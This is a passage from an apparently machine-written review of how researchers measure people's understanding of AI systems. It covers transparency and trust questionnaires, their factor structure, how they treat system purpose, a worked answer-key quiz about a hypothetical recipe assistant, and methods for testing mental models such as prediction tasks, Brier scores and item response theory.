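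Researchers validate a scale partly by checking its factor structure, meaning which items rise and fall together. Angelopoulos and colleagues expected four groups of items: explainability, legibility, predictability, and a "meta-understanding" of how the robot works. They found three using exploratory factor analysis, which searches for groups in the data, and then tested those three on new participants using confirmatory factor analysis. On a common index of fit, where values above .90 are acceptable, the English version scored .930, the Italian .943 and the German .890. People in different countries also seemed to use the response options differently for some items, so comparing average scores between languages is risky.

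A related technique suggested that all ten TechTra items reflect one underlying dimension. People who felt they knew how to use a product also tended to feel they knew how it worked. Researchers can still interpret the items individually, as Hein and colleagues recommend, but the average score does not separate understanding how a product works from knowing how to use it.

Researchers also compare a scale with related measures. TechTra-P correlated at about .6 with each part of TOROS, in the expected direction, and SIPA correlated with trust at .53 among users of the contact-tracing app and .30 among Spotify users. But the related measures are also self-reports, usually from the same people in the same sitting, so anything that leads a person to give high ratings will raise the correlations. If a researcher uses Madsen and Gregor's full 25-item score to measure trust and its five understandability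 items to measure understanding, the two scores will also correlate partly because both include the answers to those five items.

Researchers can also change the system and check whether scores change. TOROS scores do, though not always for the expected reason. Angelopoulos and colleagues separately varied whether the robot in the pictures was explainable, legible and predictable. Making the robot explainable apparently raised predictability ratings more than making it predictable did, accounting for 12% of the otherwise unexplained variation in those ratings, compared with 7%.

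The Pepper experiment is more troubling on this point than Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden operator controls the robot. The operator took the age each participant had given on a form, added one year, and had Pepper announce the result as its own estimate. The operator also identified the plants by video. So the explanations that raised perceived transparency described things the robot had not done, and participants who believed them left with a higher score and a worse mental model. How much people liked robots in general also accounted for 15% of the variation in scores, about twice as much as whether the robot had explained itself.

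TechTra may still be a good scale for what it is meant to measure. Hein and colleagues say it is "not intended to determine whether a technology is actually transparent", by which they mean whether it gives people an accurate mental model. They recommend additional questions that test knowledge for that purpose. *Measures for explainable AI* similarly warns that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

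Further validation would not remove this limit. Suppose a thousand people confidently but wrongly believe that a chatbot copies each answer from a database. Their ratings of their own understanding could still be reliable, form a clear factor and correlate with trust. Schrills and colleagues suggest that comparing SIPA scores with measures of performance could reveal who has a false impression of their own awareness. Schuff and colleagues made such a comparison with their own six-item scale of how predictable a system feels, and found that explanations changed people's ratings but not how often their predictions were correct.

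### What the items are about

Two people can also get the same score because each feels they understand a different thing about the system. The table sorts the items of all six scales by content. "Process" covers how a system works, what data it uses and why it behaves as it does. "Behaviour" covers what it does, what it will do and how accurate it is. "Use" covers operating it and benefiting from it, and "goals" covers what it is trying to achieve and for whom. Some items could go in more than one column, so the exact counts are a matter of judgement.

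| Scale | Items | Process | Behaviour | Use | Goals | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Gregor, understandability | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale (2023) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SIPA | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TOROS | 26 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| TechTra-P | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Schuff and colleagues | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **19** | **27** | **7** | **1** | **6** |

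Five of the six "other" items are about the quality of a robot's explanations. The sixth, TechTra's item on trust, is about whether it is clear how far to trust a product, so a person who is certain that a product is untrustworthy should rate the item 7.

The questionnaires have more items about a system's behaviour than about any other topic, which may match how people think about understanding. When Schuff and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" means, most mentioned predictability unprompted. Some also mentioned the system's intended purpose, which almost no questionnaire items cover.

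The word "goals" appears in both the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and TechTra, but it refers to the user's goals. Someone can understand how YouTube helps them learn to fix a tap without knowing what the company wants from them. In TechTra, this gap comes from the choice of facets. Hein and colleagues collected questions from earlier research, including "What does it achieve?", which could have led to an item about the system's objective. They filed it under usefulness, and both items they wrote for that facet are about what the user gets. Elsewhere in the article, they do note that companies may put profit before users' satisfaction and autonomy.

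TechTra's "why" item comes closer to covering goals, because in everyday speech a "why" question can be answered with a cause or a purpose. When asked why YouTube suggested a certain video, one viewer might think of the videos that similar people watched, and another of the advertisements that will play before it. Both could give the item a 6, and the score wouldn't show which of them had process understanding and which had goal understanding.

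SIPA has a similar mismatch between its theory and its questions. Schrills and colleagues write that "awareness of goals is integral" to the state they want to measure, and they cite research linking trust to the goals that people attribute to a system. But all six questionnaire items are about information and results, not goals.

The only exception among the 60 is in TOROS: "I am confused about the robot's general objectives." This item doesn't specify whether an objective is the robot's task at the moment, such as reaching its charger, or the reason a company built it. It also doesn't mention whose objectives the robot serves. It is one of ten items on illegibility, so it has little influence on anyone's score. Researchers who want to know what people think of a system's intentions, or of its developers, mostly have to use questionnaires about trust.

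## How do questionnaires ask about a system's purpose and intentions?

Trust questionnaires often include one or two items about motives because motives are part of theories of trust. Lee and See, for example, list purpose as a basis of trust, along with performance and process. How much we can learn from these items about people's understanding of a system's goals depends on how the items are worded and whether they measure anything the other items don't.

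### Suspicion of the system and trust in its makers

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the trust questionnaire that researchers now use most often with AI, though it was written for automated systems in general. People rate its 12 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Only one item mentions intent: "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output." Others, such as those on whether the system is deceptive or has integrity, imply a motive.

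The item on intent combines three questions. Someone who thinks a company built its translation program in good faith, but finds mistakes in every paragraph, should still agree with the item because they have good reason to be suspicious of the output. Jian and colleagues probably didn't design the item to measure purpose. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, point out that the team tested single words related to trust and never reported how it turned them into statements.

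An experiment with 1,485 people suggests that accuracy alone can change how people answer questions about a system's intentions. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, showed each person two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems performed well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The experimenters varied only the chatbot's performance, not its purpose. Yet the bad chatbot's average distrust score was 4.60, compared with 2.13 for the chatbot that answered correctly, and three of the four items in that score are about deception, underhandedness and suspicion. Perhaps people concluded from the absurd answers that someone meant to mislead them. They may also have used the items to express a low opinion of a chatbot that was merely inaccurate.

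*Trust in Automation Questionnaire (TiA)* (Körber, 2019) has a subscale called "Intention of the developers", which asks about the people who made the system rather than the system itself. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* lists 19 items, two of which are about developers: "The developers are trustworthy" and "The developers take my well-being seriously." Asking about developers avoids the question of whether software has intentions, and the item on well-being is at least partly about whom the system serves. But agreement doesn't show what people think the developers want. Three drivers could all strongly agree while one believes that their car's driving assistant exists to prevent crashes, another that it exists to save fuel, and the third that it exists to collect data for the next model.

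### Purpose as faith

Two other teams made subscales named after purpose. Chancey and colleagues (2017) adapted Madsen and Gregor's human-computer trust scale to fit Lee and See's theory. They relabelled its reliability items as performance, its understandability items as process, and its faith items as purpose.

The five original faith items, reprinted in the supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, are about accepting advice that one can't check. One reads "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct." Another is about believing the system over oneself when in doubt. None mentions what the system is for, so someone could agree with all five without knowing why a company built it. Unless Chancey and colleagues changed the subject of the items when they adapted them, their purpose subscale measures willingness to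 believe the system without evidence.

The relabelling has a precedent in Lee and See, who matched purpose with the faith that couples have in each other. Faith in a partner normally involves believing that the partner cares. The items about computers still cover confidence, but they leave out this belief.

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Model of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, started from a pool of 110 items from eight existing questionnaires. They defined one of their constructs, "purpose influence", as a person's "knowledge of what the automation is supposed to do". This definition is very close to goal understanding, but the items under it cover faith, certification, benevolence (the belief that designers had good intentions) and initial trust, none of which is knowledge. A later version for satellite navigation has three purpose items, two of which mention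 performance, including "I can always rely on GPS to ensure my performance."

### Scales for language models

Questions about goals would be especially useful for language models, since the company that trained a model and a business that deploys it can each give it aims that the user never sees. But newer scales include few such questions. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues present the PT-LLM-8 in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, where 752 people in the UK rated the language model they used most. The scale has one item for each of eight qualities: truthfulness, robustness, safety, privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency and compliance with the law.

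Privacy and fairness come closest to the question of whose interests a model serves, but someone could give a model the highest ratings on both without knowing how its maker earns money from it. The eight ratings also correlated closely enough for the team to treat them as one dimension (alpha = .90), so the total mainly reflects a general good or bad opinion of the model.

Yankouskaya and colleagues describe two other short questionnaires, neither of which has a dimension for purpose. The Trust-In-LLMs Index separates feelings of closeness to a language model from reliance on it. The Trust of Automated Systems Test, which is not specific to language models, combines people's sense of understanding a system with their expectations of its performance.

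### Does purpose form a factor of its own?

If people judge a system's purpose separately from its performance, factor analysis should group the items about motives apart from the items about performance.

No purpose factor appears in Jian's questionnaire. Jian and colleagues saw trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so many researchers reverse the scores of the five negative items and average all 12. This one-factor model fitted the data from the 1,485 people badly. Its RMSEA, an index of misfit that should be below .06, was .157. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust had a better but still poor RMSEA of .110, and some of the improvement may have come from also dropping two troublesome items.

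*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had searched for targets with a simulated autonomous agent. The items about motives split between the trust and distrust factors instead of forming a single purpose factor. Suspicion of intent, deception and underhandedness belonged with distrust, while integrity belonged with trust, alongside reliability and dependability. Ratings of integrity correlated at .80 with ratings of reliability, but at only .43 with the reversed item on suspicion. Some people may have understood "integrity" as an engineer would, to mean structural soundness.

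Researchers still disagree about whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues lean towards thinking they are, and describe a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but double-checks every scientific reference it gives. A single score would put this person near the middle, along with someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion. Trust was more strongly correlated with positive feelings (.40, compared with −.14 for distrust), and distrust with negative feelings (.46, compared with −.32 for trust).

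The split could instead come from the wording. All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive ones, so people who tend to agree with any statement, or who misread the negative ones, will push the two sets of items apart. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found two factors in one group of 270 people and confirmed them in another 270, but could not rule out this explanation. The correlations with feelings don't rule it out either, because the wording may also explain why negative statements go with negative feelings.

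How researchers clean their data can also affect the result. Wright and colleagues discarded questionnaires in which someone gave the same rating to most of the positive items and most of the negative ones, because they considered the answers contradictory. If trust and distrust can coexist, some of those people may have answered sincerely.

A better test would include positive statements about motives ("the developers built this to help me") and negative ones about performance ("this often makes mistakes"). The results would support treating purpose as a factor only if the items grouped by topic rather than by tone.

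Evidence from the other questionnaires is mostly negative too. Körber could not extract a factor for the developers' intentions and lists the subscale as one to reconsider. Chien and colleagues say their results largely confirm Lee and See's three bases of trust, but their analyses produced five factors for general items and five for items about satellite navigation. They then sorted the remaining items into performance, process and purpose, plus a separate group for context. They also had ratings from only 65 people for 110 items, far below the HRI Scale Database's guideline of ten people per item.

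The exception is the scale by Chancey and colleagues. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) pooled data from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments, all with the same kind of imperfect alarm. Performance, process and purpose came out as three distinct factors. In one of the experiments, a harder flying task lowered ratings of performance and process but not purpose, which also suggests that people weren't answering all the items in the same way.

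This is good evidence that the purpose items measure something distinct. But if the items are still about faith, they measure a readiness to believe the system without proof. The students also had little reason to disagree about what an engine alarm is for, so differences in their ratings are unlikely to reflect different beliefs about its goal.

Yamani and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two questionnaires. Jian's trust factor predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects. Jian's distrust factor, which contains the item on intent, predicted none of them, including purpose. Jian's questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for Chancey's in testing Lee and See's idea of purpose, and researchers may have reason to doubt both.

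### What happens when the scale gets shorter

Researchers who want to track trust from minute to minute can't keep interrupting people with a long questionnaire. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore cut Jian's 12 items to three, on whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. It chose them partly because they correlated strongly with the total score and with people's stated intention to use the system. This method favours items that resemble the rest, so an item about a separate topic is likely to be dropped. The short version leaves out the items on intent and integrity.

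The short scale still picked up differences in integrity, which the team defines as operating fairly and in line with the user's goals. In a test with 180 people, those who read about a virtual assistant with high integrity reported more trust than those who read about one with low integrity. For an assistant that helped people choose a phone plan, poor performance had lowered trust scores on the full questionnaire by 1.9 standard deviations in one study, and poor integrity had lowered them by about 2.5 in another.

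This sensitivity is an advantage in a measure of trust, but it means that two people can get the same low score even if one thinks the assistant is incompetent and the other thinks it is very good at selling expensive plans.

### Good intentions and known goals

Even a perfect purpose factor would leave a more basic problem. The items about motives measure whether people think the intentions are good, not what they think the goal is. Someone who uses a free fitness app may strongly agree that its developers take users' well-being seriously, unaware that the company built the app to sell exercise data to insurers. This person would get a high score despite misunderstanding the app's purpose. Another user may be suspicious of the app because they dislike technology companies in general, and also not know about the insurers.

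Trust questionnaires occasionally include a question with a correct answer. In one from 2008, people estimate what percentage of a teammate's responses were correct, and an experimenter can compare the estimate with the record. But that question is about performance, and no established questionnaire appears to score people's beliefs about an AI's goals against a known answer.

The reason may be that an item such as "I can trust the AI" works equally well for a car, a chatbot or an alarm, whereas an answer key for a system's goals fits only that system and can go out of date when the company retrains it. Companies may also refuse to disclose the information needed to write a key.

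### A short test with an answer key

A made-up example shows what such a questionnaire could look like. Suppose a supermarket offers a free recipe assistant, and researchers have established four facts about it:

- The supermarket built it to sell food that is close to its use-by date.
- During training, the assistant earned a point whenever a customer put such food in the basket, and nothing if the customer liked the meal.
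- The supermarket's written instructions forbid recipes with any ingredient to which the customer is allergic.
- In 100 trials where two recipes suited a request equally well, the assistant suggested the one with older ingredients 90 times.

The test has one question for each of the four senses of "goal": designer's intent, training objective, operator's instructions and predictive aim. Each question also has an "I don't know" option. Correct answers are in bold.

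| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| Why did the supermarket build the assistant? | To help customers eat healthily; **to sell food near its use-by date**; to advertise its own brand |
| What earned the assistant points in training? | Good reviews of its recipes; a larger total bill; **food near its use-by date in the basket** |
| What do its instructions forbid? | **Recipes with ingredients the customer is allergic to**; recipes over the customer's budget; recipes with alcohol |
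| If two recipes suit a request equally well, which will it usually suggest? | The one with fresher ingredients; **the one with older ingredients**; either, equally often |

A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −½. With three options, a blind guess scores ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × ½ = 0 on average, the same as answering "I don't know".

Now suppose that four customers take the test, rate Jian's item on suspicion, and fill in the three-item trust scale.

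| Customer | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Test score | Suspicion (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana thinks it promotes healthy eating | 1 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Ben knows the goal and likes saving food from the bin | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Chloe knows the goal and resents the steering | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Dev has never thought about it | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |

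Ana trusts the assistant most but understands its goal least. Ben and Chloe understand the goal equally well, but their trust differs by 3.7 points because they feel differently about the same facts. A researcher with only the trust scores would think Ana and Ben were alike.

The "I don't know" option separates Dev, who has no belief about the goal, from Ana, who has a false one. Without it, Dev would have to guess, and he would get 1.3 questions right on average and appear to know a little. The difference also matters when correcting people's beliefs, because Dev needs information, while Ana first has to give up an explanation she finds convincing.

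Researchers should report a score for each of the four questions as well as the total, since a customer might know why the supermarket built the assistant but not what it learned to do. The correct answers to the first three questions come from the supermarket's plans, training records and instructions, so they are reliable only if the supermarket is honest. An outsider can find the correct answer to the fourth without the supermarket's help by running the assistant many times.

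## How can the accuracy of a mental model be tested?

Tested understanding is how well people's answers or predictions match the facts about a system. Researchers can measure it with a quiz that has an answer key, such as the one on the recipe assistant. They can also ask people to predict what a system will do, to explain or draw how it works, or to find mistakes in an explanation. Different tasks can rank people differently, and the scoring method can change the result.

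### Five methods

*Measures for explainable AI* lists 11 methods for finding out how people think a system works. The table shows five that are suitable for testing accuracy.

| Method | What people do | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Pick the explanation or diagram closest to their own belief | Quick | People can overestimate how well they understand |
| Prediction | Say what the AI will do in test cases | Quick | Researchers must justify their choice of cases, and written reasons take work to analyse |
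| Teach-back | Explain the system in their own words | Rich detail, and explaining helps people learn | Slow to transcribe and analyse |
| Diagramming | Draw the system's parts and how they relate | Rich and thorough | Can take a long time |
| Glitch detection | Find errors planted in an explanation | Can expose people's own mistakes and oversimplifications | Researchers have to plant the errors, and people may explain them away |

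Teach-back may improve people's understanding of the system, which is useful in training but makes it harder to measure what they understood before the test.

A knowledge quiz resembles the nearest-neighbour task, except that each question has a right answer. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people saw explanations of an AI's predictions about credit applicants, then answered questions about two new applicants. One question was whether a particular feature was the most important factor in the AI's predictions for all applicants. This question can identify people who mistake an explanation of one applicant's result for a general rule.

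Researchers can score a teach-back or a diagram by breaking it into single claims and comparing them with an expert's. The expert explanation of cruise control in *Measures for explainable AI* contains six claims, including that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. A driver who mentions three of the six has a completeness score of 50%. If the driver wrongly adds that cruise control reads speed-limit signs, the score stays at 50%, so it makes sense to also report the share of the driver's claims that are true, which here is three out of four.

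Glitch detection needs a similar correction, because someone who flags every sentence will find every planted error. Suppose an explanation has 20 sentences, five of them false. A reader who flags four of the false sentences and three of the true ones has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. A reader who flags everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and the equal rates show that this reader can't tell true sentences from false ones.

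Experimenters can also build the flaw into the AI itself. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a system answered questions about pictures and explained its answers. Participants saw the pictures in full colour and didn't know that the system sometimes received them without colour. They then judged the system's abilities, including whether it could recognise colours. Even for this simple limitation, participants had difficulty using the explanations to build an accurate mental model.

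### Guesses and "I don't know"

The recipe quiz took off half a point for a wrong answer because each question had three options. With k options, a penalty of 1 ÷ (k − 1) cancels out blind guessing, which means a full point on yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows four out of ten yes-or-no answers and guesses the other six will get about seven right and three wrong, for a score of about 4, the same as if they had answered "I don't know" to those six.

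The correction works on average, but it can't show which wrong answers were guesses. A person who knows seven answers and is firmly mistaken about three would also score 4. A single question can reveal a difference between two large groups, but not whether a particular participant understood. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), for example, people showed their understanding by picking the most accurate of three AI models, so a blind guess would be right a third of the time.

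People can also score well on a prediction test without understanding the system. If a spam filter lets through 90 of 100 emails, someone who predicts "let through" every time is right 90% of the time. Researchers can account for this by choosing equal numbers of blocked and delivered emails, or by reporting how much more accurate people are than someone who always gives the same answer.

### Why predictions need confidence ratings

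*Measures for explainable AI* recommends that people give a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction. The rating helps distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses and shows whether people know the limits of their understanding.

Suppose three people each predict what a spam filter will do with ten emails, and each gets seven right. Their Brier scores can still differ, depending on how confident they were in each prediction. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in a prediction and the result, counted as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

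| Person | Confidence in the 7 right predictions | Confidence in the 3 wrong predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of everything | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Equally unsure throughout | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Knows which predictions are shaky | 95% | 55% | 0.09 |

Someone who tossed a coin for each email and reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, better than the person who was certain of every prediction. The person who was certain will also be the hardest to warn about the filter's mistakes.

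Right-or-wrong scoring has a further flaw, which is that it treats a near miss like a wild guess. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, asked 69 people to predict 17 moves by an AI playing an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. The AI rated each square by its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing, and the team scored each prediction by a formula:

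prediction error = |rating of the square the AI chose − rating of the square the person predicted|

If the AI chose a square it rated 60, predicting a square rated 58 gives an error of 2, and predicting one rated −10 gives an error of 70. When two squares have the same rating, the AI chooses between them arbitrarily, and a person who predicts the other one has an error of 0.

About half the participants had revised explanations, which included a list of the AI's five best options on its previous move. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the groups on only one of the 17 moves, while the graded score showed a difference on six. The list helped on three of those six moves and hurt on the other three, because the game had just changed course and made the list out of date. Hamid and colleagues identified the six moves by looking at charts, so the count is approximate. Still,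 the pattern suggests that some people were copying from the list instead of working out what the AI would do.

### Modelling perceived ability and difficulty

A person may expect an AI to fail a question because they think the AI is weak or because they think the question is hard. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, separate these beliefs with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The basic formula is

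x = f(a − d)

where x is the number of correct answers in a set of questions, a is the ability of whoever answers them, d is the difficulty of the set, and f converts the difference into a score, with some random noise.

The appendix to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* gives the steps inside f. The first turns the difference into a number p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

The next step divides the range from 0 to 1 into 13 equal intervals, one for each possible score from 0 to 12. With an ability of 1 and a difficulty of 0, p is 0.73, which falls in the interval for 9 correct answers. If the difficulty rises to 2, p drops to 0.27 and the score drops to 3.

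The formula can be fitted to real scores, which gives actual ability and difficulty, or to a person's guesses about someone else's scores, which gives the ability and difficulty that the person perceives. The difference between the two sets of values shows how wrong the mental model is, and in what respect.

In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and a partner's, who was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AIs whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners, so workers with an accurate mental model would have given similar estimates for both kinds of partner. Closer estimates of the partner's score earned a larger bonus, up to $2. Two-thirds of the workers saw the true scores after each set.

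People who never saw the true scores expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI to beat them by 3.0. Feedback narrowed this gap, but after 16 sets people still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans.

People also expected an AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a human's. They still expected some variation, since a version of the model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than a version with a single ability. But the perceived abilities were much more strongly correlated for AI partners than for human ones, although the true correlations were similar. After the first round with a weak AI, people lowered their estimates on all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general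 intelligence" bias. It can lead people to miss what an AI is best and worst at.

### Generalising from one answer

People usually decide what to use an AI for by trying a few things and extrapolating. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure this extrapolation in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from two standard tests of language models and covered 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's expectations, and used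 these more often. They collected 18,972 examples.

BERT scored 0.81 at predicting from the text which pairs would change people's beliefs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs 46% of the time and right answers 32%.

Vafa and colleagues use an example from maths to explain how a more capable model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. The user judges the weaker model correctly but wrongly concludes that the stronger one can do all maths, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

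| | Questions given to it | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stronger model | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can and more, but a third of its answers to this user are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, each model scores ten points. If a wrong answer does more harm, as it might in medicine, the user's mistake about the error boundary leaves them better off with the weaker model.

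To see whether this happens with real models, the team scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight of them. For each question, y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the person's belief that it would, from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on wrong answers:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The team then averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average, to give results between 0 and 1. Someone who gains one point from a right answer and loses α points from a wrong one should use the model only if b is above α ÷ (1 + α). If α is 1, they should use it only when it seems more likely to be right than wrong, and if α is 99, only when they are more than 99% confident in it. The table shows four of the eight models.

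| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

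The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it seems. An α of 99 puts almost all the weight on the questions a model got wrong, unless the model is nearly always right. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means roughly that people would have given its wrong answers a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's. The score also barely reflects how many mistakes a model makes, and a user may still be better off with a model that makes fewer. The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's predictions of what people would think. The maths example shows that a better model can be worse for a user who misjudges it, but a gap of about one percentage point doesn't show that GPT-4 was such a model.

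### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make such misjudgements because they assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They tested this with 414 maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to solve the problems that people found easy than those they found hard.

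In the experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success and 222 predicted another person's. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, predicted success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People therefore gave human difficulty less weight when predicting ChatGPT's success, but still too much. They also drew strong conclusions from failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones, as they might when assessing a student.

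This fits the trivia results fairly well, since people's estimates for an AI followed their own scores less closely than their estimates for another person did. But it also shows a limit of the simplest item response model, which assumes that the same questions are hard for every answerer. Describing an AI that fails questions people find easy and passes ones they find hard requires a separate set of difficulties for the AI.

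Errors that seem absurd to people can also discourage them from using a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is an understandable error, but advice on baby food brands is baffling. Parents who saw baffling answers lowered their expectations of the chatbot 80% more than those who saw understandable ones, and fewer of them later chose a link to it (39% compared with 49%). *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people similarly judged a model less accurate when its errors were on tasks labelled "easy".

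### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The trivia experiment used versions of GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, which were weak even by the standards of 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated it or the study of generalisation with 2026 models. Newer work on related questions suggests the mistakes persist. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people made judgements over 7,200 trials. Their experience of an AI on one task affected how accurate they expected it to be on an unrelated one, and they revised their beliefs less than the evidence justified.

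The mismatch between human and model difficulty also seems to persist in models newer than ChatGPT 3.5. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that language models have internal signals of how likely they are to solve a maths or coding problem, and that the difficulty these signals reflect differs systematically from human judgements.

People also project human choices onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the decisions GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. It scored the average prediction on a scale from 0 (matching people's own choices) to 1 (matching GPT-4o's choices). The predictions were much closer to the human choices. Unlike a plain accuracy score, this scale shows whether errors come from projecting human choices onto the AI.

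These errors may be a different size today, because better models have changed the correct answers. People who expected a language model to be about equally good at art history and maths were wrong in 2023, but the same belief would be accurate, at least for trivia, about a model that gets nearly all such questions right.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments and later ones, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood bicycles, crossbows or tides after trying to explain them. The illusion is weaker for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for procedures, such as baking. People may therefore overrate their understanding more on questionnaire items about how a system works than on items about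 how to use it.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of an AI produce the same illusion. Participants, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, played private lenders and looked at 16 loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The explanations used Shapley values, which take the difference between a borrower's predicted risk and the average and attribute part of it to each feature, such as education or credit history. A lender might see that a bad credit record raised the borrower's predicted risk a lot and a degree lowered it a little.

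In a study by Chromik and colleagues, participants rated their understanding of an AI, took a test of it, and then rated it again, lower than before. The researchers had expected this drop for two reasons. People turn a few individual explanations into a general rule, and only notice that it doesn't fit other cases when they have to apply it. They also mistake knowing the names of the features for knowing how the AI combines them. For example, having a degree might matter a great deal for one borrower and hardly at all for another, depending on the other features.

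If people rate their understanding lower after a test, their earlier ratings weren't necessarily too high, since a hard test can discourage people who understood fairly well. Researchers can check by comparing both ratings with the test score. Task order also matters. In *Explanation Navigator*, people rated how easy the explanations were to understand only after the quiz, so those ratings are probably lower than they would have been before it.

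The illusion may also depend on what an explanation omits. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) reports earlier findings that people are especially likely to misread an explanation when they struggle to notice what it leaves out. For example, a lender who reads that a borrower's degree lowered the risk may not notice that the explanation gives no information about borrowers without one.

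How well people feel they understand an AI and how well they do on tests of that understanding can favour different explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a comparison of three ways to highlight the parts of an image that influenced an AI. Which one came out best depended on whether the comparison used people's own ratings, tests of their understanding or automatic measures of the explanations. A team that relied on ratings alone could have chosen an explanation that people liked but learned less from.

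People can also misjudge how much time an AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that simple tasks would take 99 seconds without AI and 43.3 seconds with it. The actual times were 93.7 and 86.2 seconds, so the AI saved them under eight seconds instead of almost a minute. Their estimate for working without AI was close, and most of the error came from overestimating how much the AI would help. After working with the AI, participants agreed even more strongly that it saved time.

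### Does one test capture a mental model?

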